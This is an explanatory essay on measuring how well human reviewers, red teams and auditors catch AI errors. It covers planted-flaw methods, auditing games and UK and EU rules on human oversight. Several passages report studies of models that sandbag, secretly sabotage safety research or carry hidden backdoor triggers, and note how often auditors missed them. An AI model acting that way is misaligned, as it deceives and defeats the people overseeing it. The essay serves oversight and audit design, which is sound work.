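Everyone in the experiments also knew they were being studied, and the programmers wore glasses that recorded their eye movements. People who know they are being watched usually take more care, so ordinary reviewers might catch fewer errors. But the participants knew that nothing would happen if they were wrong. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would have checked more if the work had mattered. A reviewer whose mistake could bring down a payment system has more reason to be careful,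 at least on the changes that look dangerous. Nobody has measured which of these opposing effects is larger for people who oversee AI.

Many participants were not professionals at the work they were checking, so the experiments should understate how well professionals catch errors. Advanced programmers resolved more defects than beginners, and very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, which simulated breast imaging decisions with 20 trainee radiologists, found that more training strongly protected against automation bias, although the sample was very small.

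Expertise doesn't always help. The Greek teachers were marking their own subject and still left much of the error uncorrected. Digital Health Insights reports on a study led by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas in which doctors appeared no better at identifying an AI's classification errors than lay people had been in an earlier study. As AI is used for harder work, even professionals may have to judge answers beyond their knowledge, as the freelancers did with answers about surgery.

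The material in the experiments was also much simpler than most real work. A programmer had to check one short function against a written list of requirements, while a reviewer at a company may have to work out what a change to dozens of files was supposed to do. This suggests that reviewers miss more errors in practice. However, they may know the code well, and they can usually ask a colleague or run a much larger set of tests.

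This evidence is also dated. The freelancers judged GPT-4 and the doctors in the first trial used GPT-4o, and both models are now well behind the best. Newer models presumably make fewer easily caught mistakes, such as a wrong digit, so their remaining errors should be more like the broken rules that only 31% of workers caught. The same people could then catch a smaller share of the AI's errors, even though it made fewer of them.

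Working overseers probably miss a larger share of subtle errors than skilled people do in these experiments, mainly because such errors are rare in their work. The evidence does not support a numerical estimate, and applying the 39% from 36 programmers to a company's engineers would certainly be wrong.

Research in ordinary workplaces has had somewhat different results. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports on a trial in real clinics, where some doctors received an AI's assessment of the patient beforehand. The researchers could not reliably tell these doctors' notes from those of doctors who had received nothing, which is evidence that the doctors did not copy the assessments wholesale. But no errors had been planted in the assessments, so the trial can't show what the doctors would have done with a wrong one.

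None of these experiments covertly tested people who oversee AI for a living. Pistillo and colleagues knew of no published test of this kind for the people who review flagged agent transcripts. Megalokonomou told Dolan that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed rather than tested". The closest is the study that added 50 cancer cases to a hospital's screening queue, because the radiologists were doing their ordinary jobs with software that marked suspicious places on the images. But they still read every mammogram themselves, whereas an engineer who reviews an AI agent's code starts from work the agent has already reported as finished.

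## Planted flaws for red-teamers and auditors to find

Red-teamers are harder to test than reviewers because they search a whole AI system, perhaps for two weeks, and there is no complete list of its flaws to score them against. If a red team finds nothing, its report will look much the same whether the system is safe or the team searched badly.

Statistics can help a little, even without planted flaws. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next use of a system will produce a kind of failure that has not yet appeared in testing. The classic estimate is the share of test runs that produced a kind of failure seen only once. If five kinds of failure each appeared once in 1,000 runs, the chance that the next run shows a new kind is about 0.5%. The paper's method gives an upper limit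 on this chance that stays valid even if the developer checks it after every run and stops testing as soon as it is low enough.

This method is useful for failures that come up in ordinary use. But a backdoor triggered only by a particular phrase might not appear in a million ordinary requests, and red-teamers are meant to find such flaws. The method also needs somebody to recognise each failure, and it doesn't measure how good the red-teamers are.

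### Estimating what the team missed

In 1972 Harlan Mills of IBM proposed fault seeding to address this problem in software testing. *Software Quality* (Pfleeger, 1998) explains that one member of a test team puts a known number of faults into a program, and the others find as many as they can. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* (Cameron, 2013) specifies that nobody tells the testers about the seeding, which makes it a blind test.

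Suppose the tester plants S flaws, and the team finds s of them along with n real ones. If the team finds the same share of both kinds, and N is the total number of real flaws, then

n/N = s/S

N = nS/s

For example, a tester plants 20 flaws in an AI system, and a red team finds 12 of them, along with 30 real flaws. The team caught 60% of the planted flaws, so the 30 real flaws it found are probably about 60% of all the real flaws. The estimate is 30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50 real flaws, with 20 of them still unfound.

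That estimate is rough because the 95% confidence interval for a catch rate of 12 out of 20 runs from 36% to 81%. The number of flaws still hidden could be between about 7 and 53.

If the team finds no real flaws, the formula estimates zero, whether the team caught 18 of the planted flaws or only 2. The number of real flaws the team could plausibly have missed is more useful. If the team finds each flaw with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of missing all k real flaws is (1 − p)ᵏ. The table shows the largest k for which that chance is at least 5%.

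| Planted flaws found (of 20) | Real flaws the team could plausibly have missed |
|---|---|
| 18 | 1 |
| 12 | 3 |
| 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 28 |

An empty report is fairly reassuring from a red team that usually finds planted flaws, but means very little from one that usually misses them. This is probably the best argument for planting flaws for red teams to find.

High confidence in a search requires many planted flaws. Suppose the system has one real flaw, and the team keeps searching until it has found all S planted ones. The team misses the real flaw only if it would have been the last of the S + 1 flaws to be found, which has a probability of 1/(S + 1). Finding all 10 planted flaws and nothing else therefore gives 91% confidence, and reaching 98% requires 49 planted flaws. This confidence is the probability that the team would have found a real flaw if there were one, not the probability that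 the software has no faults, as Pfleeger describes it.

### Planted flaws that are too easy or too hard

All of these calculations require the planted flaws to be about as hard to find as the real ones. If the team in the example finds 60% of the planted flaws but only 30% of the real ones, the 30 real flaws it found are out of a total of 100. The formula still gives a total of 50, so the team would conclude that 20 real flaws remain hidden when there are actually 70.

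*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) tested fuzzers, which are programs that look for bugs by feeding software many unusual inputs. In 16 test programs, the fuzzers found 828 of 978 planted bugs, or 85%. Some of that software also contained real bugs that people had already reported, 50 in all, and the fuzzers found none of them. Fault seeding would therefore have given an estimate of zero real bugs. One likely reason is that the planted bugs were close to the code that runs most often, where fuzzers spend most of their time. People search differently, but a tester in a hurry will probably also plant flaws in obvious places.

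Planted flaws aren't necessarily easier to find than real ones. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes an experiment with 408 versions of a program, each with one planted error. Both the planted and the real errors varied widely in difficulty, and the two kinds were about equally hard to find overall. However, a planted error occasionally corrected a real one. A red team that has searched a deliberately flawed model therefore can't be sure that the version without planted flaws has the same real flaws.

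Flaws planted in AI models can be much too hard to find. A 2023 competition gave contestants language models with hidden triggers, phrases that made a model produce a particular malicious text. The contestants knew the text and had to work out the phrase. The best attempts scored about 0.17 for similarity to the true phrases, and random guesses scored 0.14, according to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026). But Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) report in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* that the models also had triggers nobody had intended, which were hard to tell from the planted ones. An attacker could use one of these just as well, so a red-teamer who finds one deserves credit even though it isn't in the answer key.

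### Auditing a model with something hidden in it

The auditing game is the closest AI research has come to testing red-teamers. One group gives a model a hidden flaw or objective, and another group, the auditors, tries to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the hidden objective in a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues. With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%.

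Later games added harmless models, so auditors could also raise false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of three or four people five models. Some were sandbagging, or hiding their abilities during tests. The others were harmless but had odd habits that might look suspicious. In the first phase, the auditors could question the models and examine their internal workings. After 160 person-hours, they had classified one of the five correctly, having missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. In the second phase, they could also train the models, and after another 80 person-hours they classified two of the five correctly.

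A single Anthropic researcher did much better in a game described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). He had two hours to work out which of five models had learned to sabotage the company's work. Three had, and he classified all five correctly. An AI agent had already produced about 2,100 test conversations for him. The agent's summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, and he found the other two by reading the most suspicious conversations himself.

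This is an unusually realistic test of a person, because the researcher plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits before a model's release. But the saboteurs didn't try to hide what they were doing, and some wrote down their intentions. The result suggests that he would notice a blatant saboteur, though Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that subtle sabotage would be much harder to detect.

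In the largest of these exercises with human auditors, the auditors examined research rather than models. For *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), one researcher carried out 10 AI safety projects honestly and then repeated them with deliberate flaws, producing 10 honest records and 12 sabotaged ones. Twenty-five auditors performed 104 audits, each with 90 minutes of working time. They had the code, the logs, the final report and two audits written by an AI model, and they could run experiments and use other AI tools.

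Auditors fully identified the planted flaw in 27 of 155 opportunities, or 17%, and partly identified it in another 14. For 16 of the 33 flaws, no auditor made even a partial identification. The auditors also had trouble telling which records were sabotaged. If they had flagged every record they rated at least 54% likely to be sabotaged, they would have caught 51% of the sabotaged records and wrongly flagged 31% of the others. That corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5, compared with 1.4 for the radiologists who read planted mammograms in the clinic.

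Auditors who found one flaw did not necessarily find the others. In one record, four of five auditors fully identified a serious flaw and the fifth partly identified it, but none found either of the other two serious flaws. A covert test that planted only one flaw and counted the audit as a success if anyone found it would overstate how thorough the audit was.

The best AI models probably did better than the people. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the flaws, although it could not run experiments. The human auditors' experience varied, and Shenoy and colleagues think people with more safety research experience might do significantly better. Still, a company that wants to know how good its auditing is should test the AI auditors on the same flaws, which is cheaper and easier to repeat than testing people.

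### How much the choice of flaw matters

The success rates in these exercises range from 17% to 100%, and much of the difference probably comes from what the testers planted. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent audit 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours. Its average success rate was 51% on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest, though both groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how the researchers had trained the models.

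Flaws in simpler systems can be much easier to find. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), an AI auditor found the planted flaw in 23 of 24 models that predict medical outcomes. In some of the models, the testers had made a risk factor count in the wrong direction, and the auditor missed only the one where this reversed effect was smallest.

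The person planting the flaws may also know which ones will be hard to find. The researcher who sabotaged the AI safety projects rated how easily auditors would catch each attempt, and these ratings were moderately accurate. Auditors caught none of the attempts the researcher rated hardest to catch. A company that tests its own red team could therefore get roughly the score it wants by its choice of flaws, even without meaning to.

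### What the auditors knew

The auditors in all these tests knew they were taking part in an exercise, and Shenoy and colleagues told theirs that each record had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. Secrecy matters less for red-teamers than for reviewers, but it could affect how long they keep looking. An auditor who knows that half the models have something hidden in them has good reason to continue after a week of finding nothing, while one checking the fifth ordinary release in a row, just before a planned launch, may decide that the model is fine.

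Expecting a flaw makes false alarms more likely, as in declared tests of reviewers. This may be partly why Taylor's team flagged three harmless models.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how often a company's oversight catches an AI system instructed to sabotage the company's research. They would do this in an isolated copy of the company's systems, which is safer than using the real ones but easier to recognise as a test.

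### Hiding a flaw in the release candidate

To test a red team covertly, a company would have to give it a flawed model that the team believes is the next release. Somebody outside the team would copy the real candidate, plant a flaw in the copy and confirm that the flaw works. The copy would then have to reach the red team with the usual name, documents and deadline. The team might still notice something odd. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that deliberately planted behaviours may leave traces that make a model easier to audit than one whose problems arose naturally.

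The company also needs to make sure that nobody releases the copy. Houston's crime laboratory accidentally uploaded two test profiles to the national DNA database, and a flawed model could do far more damage. The release system should identify the copy and block its release, even if everyone on the red team approves it. The company should also keep the copy's outputs out of the training data for later models.

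As with fictional bombs at airports, the tester has to reveal the planted flaw as soon as somebody reports it. Otherwise the company might delay a launch or alert a regulator because of a problem it created itself.

A harmless flaw, such as a habit of recommending a fictional brand of toothpaste, would be the safest kind to plant. But a red-teamer who is checking whether the model will help with weapons might notice the recommendation and not think it worth reporting. A dangerous flaw would be a more realistic test, but losing control of it would be worse. One compromise is to plant the flaw in the software around the model, for example by giving an AI agent access to a folder of fake secrets that it should not be able to open. This is easy to undo, although it doesn't test whether the team can find problems in the model itself.

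### Is it worth the red team's time?

The game run by Taylor and colleagues took 240 person-hours. If a company gave its red team a decoy model unrelated to any real release, all the time spent on it would be lost. With a flawed copy of the real candidate, most of the work would still be useful, because the team would be looking for real flaws at the same time. The team would have to repeat its successful attacks on the clean version, in case the planted flaw had created or hidden some of the problems, but software could do much of that.

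The larger difficulty is that these tests produce few results. A company that releases four models a year and plants one flaw in each would need five years to get 20 results. By then the team, the models and the methods of attack would all have changed. Planting five flaws at once would be faster, but they might interfere with one another, and a team that found three would probably guess it was being tested. The company also can't reuse a flaw on people who have learned the answer.

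A covert test is therefore a poor way to measure a red team's skill, and declared exercises with many flaws are better for that. A covert test can still catch a team that has stopped searching properly. The planted flaw should be one that most competent red-teamers would find in a declared exercise, because the company would learn little from a team missing a very obscure one. If a team misses an easy flaw in a real pre-release search, the company has good reason to look into how the team spent its two weeks.

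A company with two red teams can also estimate how many flaws they missed without planting any. The teams search the same system separately, and the company compares their lists. In Pfleeger's example, one team finds 25 faults and the other finds 30, including 15 that the first team also found. The first team found half of the second team's faults. If it also found half of all the faults, there are 50 in total.

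This method underestimates the total when both teams find the same easy flaws, and the audits by Shenoy and colleagues suggest how large the error can be. Counting partial finds as half, one audit found 21.9% of the planted flaws on average, and two audits together found 33.9%, so both found 9.9%. Applied to all 33 flaws, that is about 7.2 per audit and 3.3 found by both. The estimated total would be 7.2 × 7.2 ÷ 3.3, or about 16, which is half the true number. The company should treat the result as a minimum, but it can get this estimate without deceiving its red-teamers or building a flawed model.

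## What regulators ask of human reviewers, and the UK's mystery shopping option

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests something close to a blind test for people who review AI decisions. Its guidance page for technical and compliance staff, *Human review*, lists "mystery shopping exercises" as an option for organisations to consider. A mystery shopper poses as an ordinary customer to see how a shop treats people. Here, an organisation would present a fake case as a real one to see whether the reviewer checks it.

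### What the ICO seems to mean

The ICO does not make clear how the exercise should work when it writes that "deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI". Taken literally, this means the tester would give reviewers false information after they disagree with the AI, perhaps to see whether they back down. On that reading, a reviewer who approved everything would never be tested.

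The ICO probably had a different test in mind, in which the organisation arranges for the AI to be wrong and sees whether the reviewer overrules it. The idea is clearer in an earlier draft, *Guidance on the AI auditing framework* (2020), which suggests periodically giving reviewers "deliberately misleading data that the human should disagree with the AI" [sic].

For example, a lender could invent a loan applicant whose payslips show £2,000 a month and enter £20,000 in the field that the AI reads. The AI recommends the loan, and a reviewer who checks the payslips should refuse it. The test works only if the reviewer can see a document that shows the correct figure.

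The applicant should be fictional, because false data in a real person's file could lead to a wrong decision about them. The lender also has to keep the case out of any data it uses to retrain the AI, because a stray test case could introduce errors into the AI's future decisions. The ICO lists mystery shopping among the measures to stop reviewers' mistakes from having the same effect.

The ICO lists mystery shopping under "options to consider" rather than "ways to meet our expectations", so it is optional. The "ways to meet our expectations" include logging reviewers' decisions, giving them a manageable caseload and testing the process on a sample of decisions. Neither version of the guidance sets a number of test cases or a pass mark. Both versions describe only test cases where the AI is wrong, so a tester who wanted to count false alarms would have to add cases where it is right.

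### When a person's approval does not count

Whether reviewers really check has legal consequences in the UK. Under article 22A of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, such as refusing them a benefit or a job, the organisation must give them information about it and let them respond to it, contest it and have a person intervene. Tighter restrictions apply to decisions based on sensitive data.

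The law used to prohibit these automated decisions except under specific conditions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced most of that prohibition with safeguards, according to the ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). A company that finds its reviewers are not actually reviewing decisions can therefore stop claiming human review, automate the decisions openly and apply the safeguards. This may be better for the people affected, who would at least know that they could ask for a person to look at their case.

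The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of its draft guidance on automated decision-making, explains what counts as meaningful involvement. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision while there is still time to change it
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the authority to alter the decision
- understand how the system works and where it can go wrong
- consider the relevant data.

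The reviewer should do this for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. An organisation can still test its reviewers on a sample of cases.

The draft tells organisations to record how the human took part, but its explanation of meaningful involvement doesn't mention testing reviewers. Consultation on it closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO is keeping the previous version until it finalises the new one. In its note *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected the final guidance later in the year, ahead of a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Regulations that took effect on 12 May require the ICO to write that code, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026). If the ICO wants to make reviewer testing more than an option, the code would be an obvious place to do it.

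None of the five conditions is about how many errors a reviewer catches. Many of the programmers who missed planted defects in AI-written code had run extra checks, and a reviewer who did the same would probably count as meaningfully involved. The legal question is mainly whether anyone is checking at all. Fairly obvious planted errors are the best way to test that, as they are with red teams.

Suppose a careful reviewer catches 90% of obvious errors, and that the misses are independent. The chance of missing two in a row is 0.1², or 1%, so two misses are good evidence that a reviewer is not checking. If the errors are so subtle that a careful reviewer catches only 40%, the chance of missing n in a row is 0.6ⁿ, which doesn't fall below 5% until n reaches six.

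A record of such tests could help an organisation defend itself against a claim that its decisions are solely automated. The ICO's older guidance, *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the AI and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. If reviewers agree with the AI on nearly every real case but catch most of the planted errors, their test results are good evidence that they do assess its output.

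### Rubber-stamped job applications

The ICO has looked at how this works in recruitment, where employers use software to score applicants. It spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Most thought their software only supported people's decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its report on the findings, concludes that in practice they were using it to make solely automated decisions.

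Employers generally told the ICO that hiring managers had to review the scores and choose candidates themselves. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring applicants. In one case study, the software marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager concentrates on the green candidates, reviews some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red candidates' rejections solely automated, even though a person clicked the button, so these candidates can have different legal rights from others who applied for the same job.

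An employer could easily miss this problem by planting only one kind of test case. Suppose it gives ten unqualified fictional candidates a green score and ten excellent ones a red score. A manager who reads only the green applications might catch nine of the ten wrong green scores and none of the wrong red ones. If the employer had planted only the unqualified candidates, it would have recorded a 90% catch rate and concluded that its managers were careful.

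Thirty employers are too few to show how common rubber-stamping is across the economy, but the findings are a good reason to doubt what organisations report about their own oversight. The ICO's impact assessment cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. Many of the employers in the recruitment study would presumably have given equally reassuring answers.

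The same problem affects estimates of how common automated decisions are. In 2024, only 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data reported making them. The ICO's assessment suggests that the true figure is low because many systems retain some human involvement. This may overstate how much humans are involved, because an employer that rubber-stamps rejections would also have described its system as having human involvement.

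### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further than UK data protection law in requiring oversight to be effective. Under Article 14, providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine, must build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider is usually the company that developed the system. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it.

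Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe this is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. They worry that providers will treat it as a duty only to print a warning. Warnings are easy to add, but the experiments with planted errors suggest that people who know an AI can be wrong still accept many of its mistakes.

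For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, the organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. There are some exceptions for policing and border control. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. If they judge independently, both will confirm only 1% of the false matches, but at least one will reject 19% of the true ones. It is sensible to accept more wrong rejections when a false match could get an innocent person arrested.

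Article 14 doesn't mention testing overseers, covertly or otherwise, and most of its duties are not yet in force. An amending regulation moved the deadline for high-risk systems in eight listed areas, including hiring, to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for other high-risk systems to August 2028. Mills reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) that the oversight duties did not change. Raposo, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), considers the amendments mostly cosmetic and the demands on high-risk systems excessive. People who find those demands excessive would presumably also object to compulsory tests of overseers.

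Neither law would usually apply to an engineer who reviews AI-written code. The UK rules concern decisions about individual people, and Article 14 covers only high-risk uses. Both were written for decisions such as whether to reject a job application, even though a missed backdoor could harm far more people than one wrong rejection.

### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways for a regulator to find out whether overseers, such as those at a bank, can do what Article 14 requires. An auditor can go through a checklist, or researchers can measure whether the overseers detect bad outputs and correct them.

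The table shows how the two might differ. Three of the checklist items come from Langer and colleagues, and the other entries in the last two columns are illustrative.

| What overseers must be able to do | Checklist item | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits | They had adequate training | Ask which of ten new cases the AI is likely to get wrong |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Somebody told them about it | Plant wrong outputs with convincing explanations |
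| Overrule the system | Their job description allows it | See whether they reject a planted error |
| Stop the system | There is a stop button | Run a drill in a copy of the system |

Checklists are quick and cheap, and every organisation can answer the same questions. But they mostly show that the conditions for good oversight exist. In the ICO's case study, the hiring manager had been trained to review every score, which would count in the employer's favour on a checklist.

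A checklist also has no obvious end point. Langer and colleagues point out that one could add requirements about the overseer's skills or the length of a shift almost indefinitely. It is unclear, too, how often an auditor should repeat the exercise.

Experiments come much closer to answering the question, but they need people who know how to design and interpret them. Results from one workplace may not apply to another. The company also has to decide whether to repeat the experiment whenever the AI or the staff change, which for many AI systems would be every few months. A small company might reasonably decide not to use AI at all rather than take on this work.

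Some duties are difficult to test because people can reasonably disagree about the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example in which ten men and ten women apply for a job, and the AI selects four men and three women for interview. The provider's rule is that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The women's rate (30%) is only 75% of the men's (40%), so the selection breaks the rule. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and an overseer may reasonably consider the selection fair. EU discrimination law doesn't settle the matter with a simple percentage. An "unfair" shortlist is therefore harder to plant as a test case than a misread qualification, where the tester knows that the overseer should object.

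Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. But a checklist may give a clear result that is wrong. An overseer with a training certificate, a stop button and the authority to use it passes every item, even if they never read the AI's outputs. It would be better to test some organisations chosen at random, as well as those where overseers overrule the AI much less often than it is known to make mistakes.

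Planting errors in ordinary work could be a cheaper experiment, since it needs no laboratory and the overseers are already there. Langer and colleagues imagine studies in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record what they catch. The overseers would probably know they were being tested, and Langer and colleagues don't discuss planting errors covertly.

Regular tests would also help show whether overseers have automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a single bad decision rarely shows it, because the overseer might have made the same mistake without the AI. Showing bias usually takes many decisions, and recreating the conditions after something has gone wrong would be slow and expensive. They expect courts to rely on experts who review the records, for example by checking whether decisions were made suspiciously quickly. An organisation that had planted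 errors every month would have much more direct evidence, although a court would still have to decide whether the planted errors resembled the real one.

Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may encourage overseers to overrule the AI too often, because the law mentions the tendency to trust AI too much but not the tendency to trust it too little. A test that counts only the AI errors reviewers miss would make this worse. For example, a bank's reviewers might improve their scores by refusing good loans, which would harm customers.

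### Distrusting overseers without blaming them

Laux also argues more broadly that human oversight of AI, especially in government, should be designed the way democratic institutions are, with suspicion of the people in them. Laux calls this institutionalised distrust. Democracies hold elections, separate powers and use juries partly because any official or juror might be incompetent or corrupt. These institutions are easier to trust because they don't depend on every individual being trustworthy.

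He wants organisations to justify their oversight, preferably with evidence that it works. He also wants them to rotate outside auditors, have groups make some decisions, and let people appeal. These measures can conflict. For instance, rotation makes it harder for an auditor to get too close to a company, but auditors then leave just as they have learned how the company's systems work.

Covert tests fit this argument quite well, although Laux doesn't specifically propose them. An organisation that distrusts its overseers in his sense would not take their word that they read everything. It would also distrust the tester, which is another reason to let outsiders set some of the cases.

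One objection is that this puts the suspicion on the wrong people. If a reviewer has fifteen seconds per case and a screen that hides the relevant data, a missed error is more the fault of whoever designed the job than of the reviewer. Laux and Ruschemeier list workload, the interface and task complexity among the causes of automation bias, along with tiredness and personality. A rule that only requires reviewers to be aware of their own bias does nothing about most of these causes. It also gives the organisation someone to blame when the AI makes a mistake.

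This is a good objection to punishing reviewers for every miss, but a weaker one to testing them. If 18 of 20 reviewers miss the same planted error, the organisation probably has a problem with its software, training or workload. If only one misses it, and that person also misses most other planted errors, the problem may well be the reviewer. The organisation could also give half of the reviewers twice as long per case and see whether they catch more. Without such tests, designers can keep insisting that reviewers will catch whatever the AI gets wrong.

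The ICO seems to accept this. In its older guidance, it makes senior leaders and data scientists share responsibility for meaningful review, and tells organisations to make sure reviewers aren't afraid of being penalised for overruling the AI. The 2020 draft lists responses to poor results, including reducing the workload and redesigning the AI, as well as retraining reviewers and rechecking the decisions of a "rogue" reviewer.

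Neither the ICO's guidance nor Article 14 requires covert testing of reviewers. More detailed requirements could come from the ICO's code or from the technical standards that European and international bodies were developing in 2025 to support the AI Act. Laux wants such standards to make organisations disclose how well their overseers perform.

Published results are hard to find. The ICO doesn't name any organisation that has tried mystery shopping on its AI reviewers, and Apollo Research knew of no published test of the people who review flagged transcripts at AI companies. Some organisations may be running such tests privately, but they have little reason to publish a bad result, which in the UK could be evidence that their supposedly human decisions were automated.

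## What a covert testing programme for AI overseers would cost and risk

Suppose an insurance company uses an AI system to write letters telling customers what their policies cover. Twenty reviewers each check 200 letters a day, or 20,000 a week in total. One letter in a thousand is wrong, so each reviewer sees about one wrong letter a week. If the reviewers miss 30% of these, six wrong letters go out every week, or about 300 a year. The company doesn't know this miss rate and wants to measure it by planting errors.

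### How many errors to plant

Suppose the company plants 50 errors and the reviewers miss 15. The uncertainty in a measured share p depends on its standard error,

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of planted errors. Here that is √(0.3 × 0.7/50), or about 6.5 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either way. Wilson's method, a refinement that works better for small samples, gives an interval from 19% to 44%. With 400 planted errors and 120 misses, the interval runs from 26% to 35%.

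From fifty planted errors, the company could therefore estimate that between four and nine wrong letters go out each week, which is enough to show that it has a problem. But to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new review screen had cut misses from 30% to 20%, the company would need about 290 planted errors before the change and 290 after it.

Scoring one reviewer takes much longer than scoring a team of 20. At one planted error per reviewer per week, the team collects 400 results in 20 weeks, but each reviewer has only 20. Even if every reviewer's true miss rate were 30%, about one of the 20 would miss ten or more by chance and look much worse than the rest. Collecting 50 results for one reviewer would take nearly a year and would still leave an interval of 19% to 44% around a measured miss rate of 30%.

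The cost depends mainly on how long it takes to make a convincing error. If writing one takes an hour, having a second person check it takes half an hour, and inserting it, scoring it and cleaning up afterwards takes a quarter of an hour, each error requires an hour and three-quarters of staff time.

| Planted per reviewer | Errors compared with ordinary work | Time to plant 400 across the team | Time to plant 50 for one reviewer | Testers' hours per week |
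|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a day (5% of letters) | about 50 times as common | 2 days | 1 week | 1,750 |
| 1 a day | 6 times as common | 4 weeks | 10 weeks | 175 |
| 1 a week | twice as common | 20 weeks | 50 weeks | 35 |

At the fastest pace, the company would need 44 full-time testers to check on 20 reviewers. At the slowest, it would need slightly less than one. Houston's crime laboratory considered two the minimum for its own programme.

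The company could avoid most of this work by putting the same error in a different letter for each of the 20 reviewers. One new error a week would then take about six and a half hours. Comparisons between reviewers would also be fairer, though a reviewer who spotted the error might warn the others.

But reusing errors makes the result less informative, because nearly everyone will catch an easy error and miss a hard one. If the errors varied in difficulty about as much as the silent defects given to the 36 programmers, 400 results from 20 errors would give only about as much information as 100 independent ones. The interval would widen to roughly 22–39%.

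If the results helped the company reduce misses from 30% to 25%, one fewer wrong letter would go out each week. Thirty-five hours of work is a lot to prevent a letter that misstates a small fee, but very little if the letter would have wrongly told somebody that their cancer treatment isn't covered.

### Planting that changes the work

At 5%, a reviewer sees a wrong letter about ten times a day instead of once a week. People miss a smaller share of errors when errors are common, so the company might spend a great deal of money to measure a miss rate of 15% when the rate in ordinary work is still 30%.

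Planting one error a week only doubles the error rate, which probably distorts the result much less. The company could check this by randomly assigning half the reviewers to get one planted error a week and half to get one a day, using the same errors for both groups. If the daily group missed a clearly smaller share, the faster pace would be changing how they work. Detecting a difference between miss rates of 30% and 20% would again take about 290 results per group, which would take the weekly group 29 weeks.

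Extra alertness may be useful, and if the planting never stops, it becomes the reviewers' ordinary state, so the measurement is accurate. But it can also lead to more false alarms. If the share of good letters that reviewers send back rose from 1% to 2%, there would be 40 more false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, sorting them out would take almost seven hours, so the company would need nearly one more full-time employee in addition to the testers. The faster pace of planting makes sense only where planted errors are easy to make and a missed error does serious harm.

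### Making errors with secure answers

The simplest way to plant an error is to take a letter known to be correct and change one fact, such as the amount the customer must pay towards a claim. The tester can give the unchanged letter to another reviewer to see whether that person objects to it.

Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, proposes using matched cases to test how well AI systems judge chemistry experiments. Only one fact should differ between them, because otherwise nobody can tell what the evaluator reacted to. Changing only one fact is hard. In Lavinda's pilot, one of the five altered cases also added a statement about purity, and another combined a changed volume with a misleading label.

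The pilot also shows why testers should score finding an error separately from fixing it. The AI system eventually noticed that the scale of one experiment was wrong, but it kept a conclusion it had reached using that scale. A reviewer might likewise notice that an amount in a letter looks odd and replace it with another wrong amount. An insurer that counted this as a success would still send out a wrong letter.

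Some cases will turn out unusable. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains correct and flawed answers to difficult questions, with experts' notes on what was wrong. The experts marked only 222 of the 319 medical items as reliable. A company that discarded the same share would need to draft about 29 errors to get 20 usable ones.

Establishing the correct answer is much harder when the AI knows more than the tester. On the flawed medical answers, the best AI model correctly described the error 80% of the time, and a single clinician did so 34% of the time. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that a panel of clinicians might have done better. But a hospital that let one clinician write its answer key could easily mark reviewers' correct answers as wrong.

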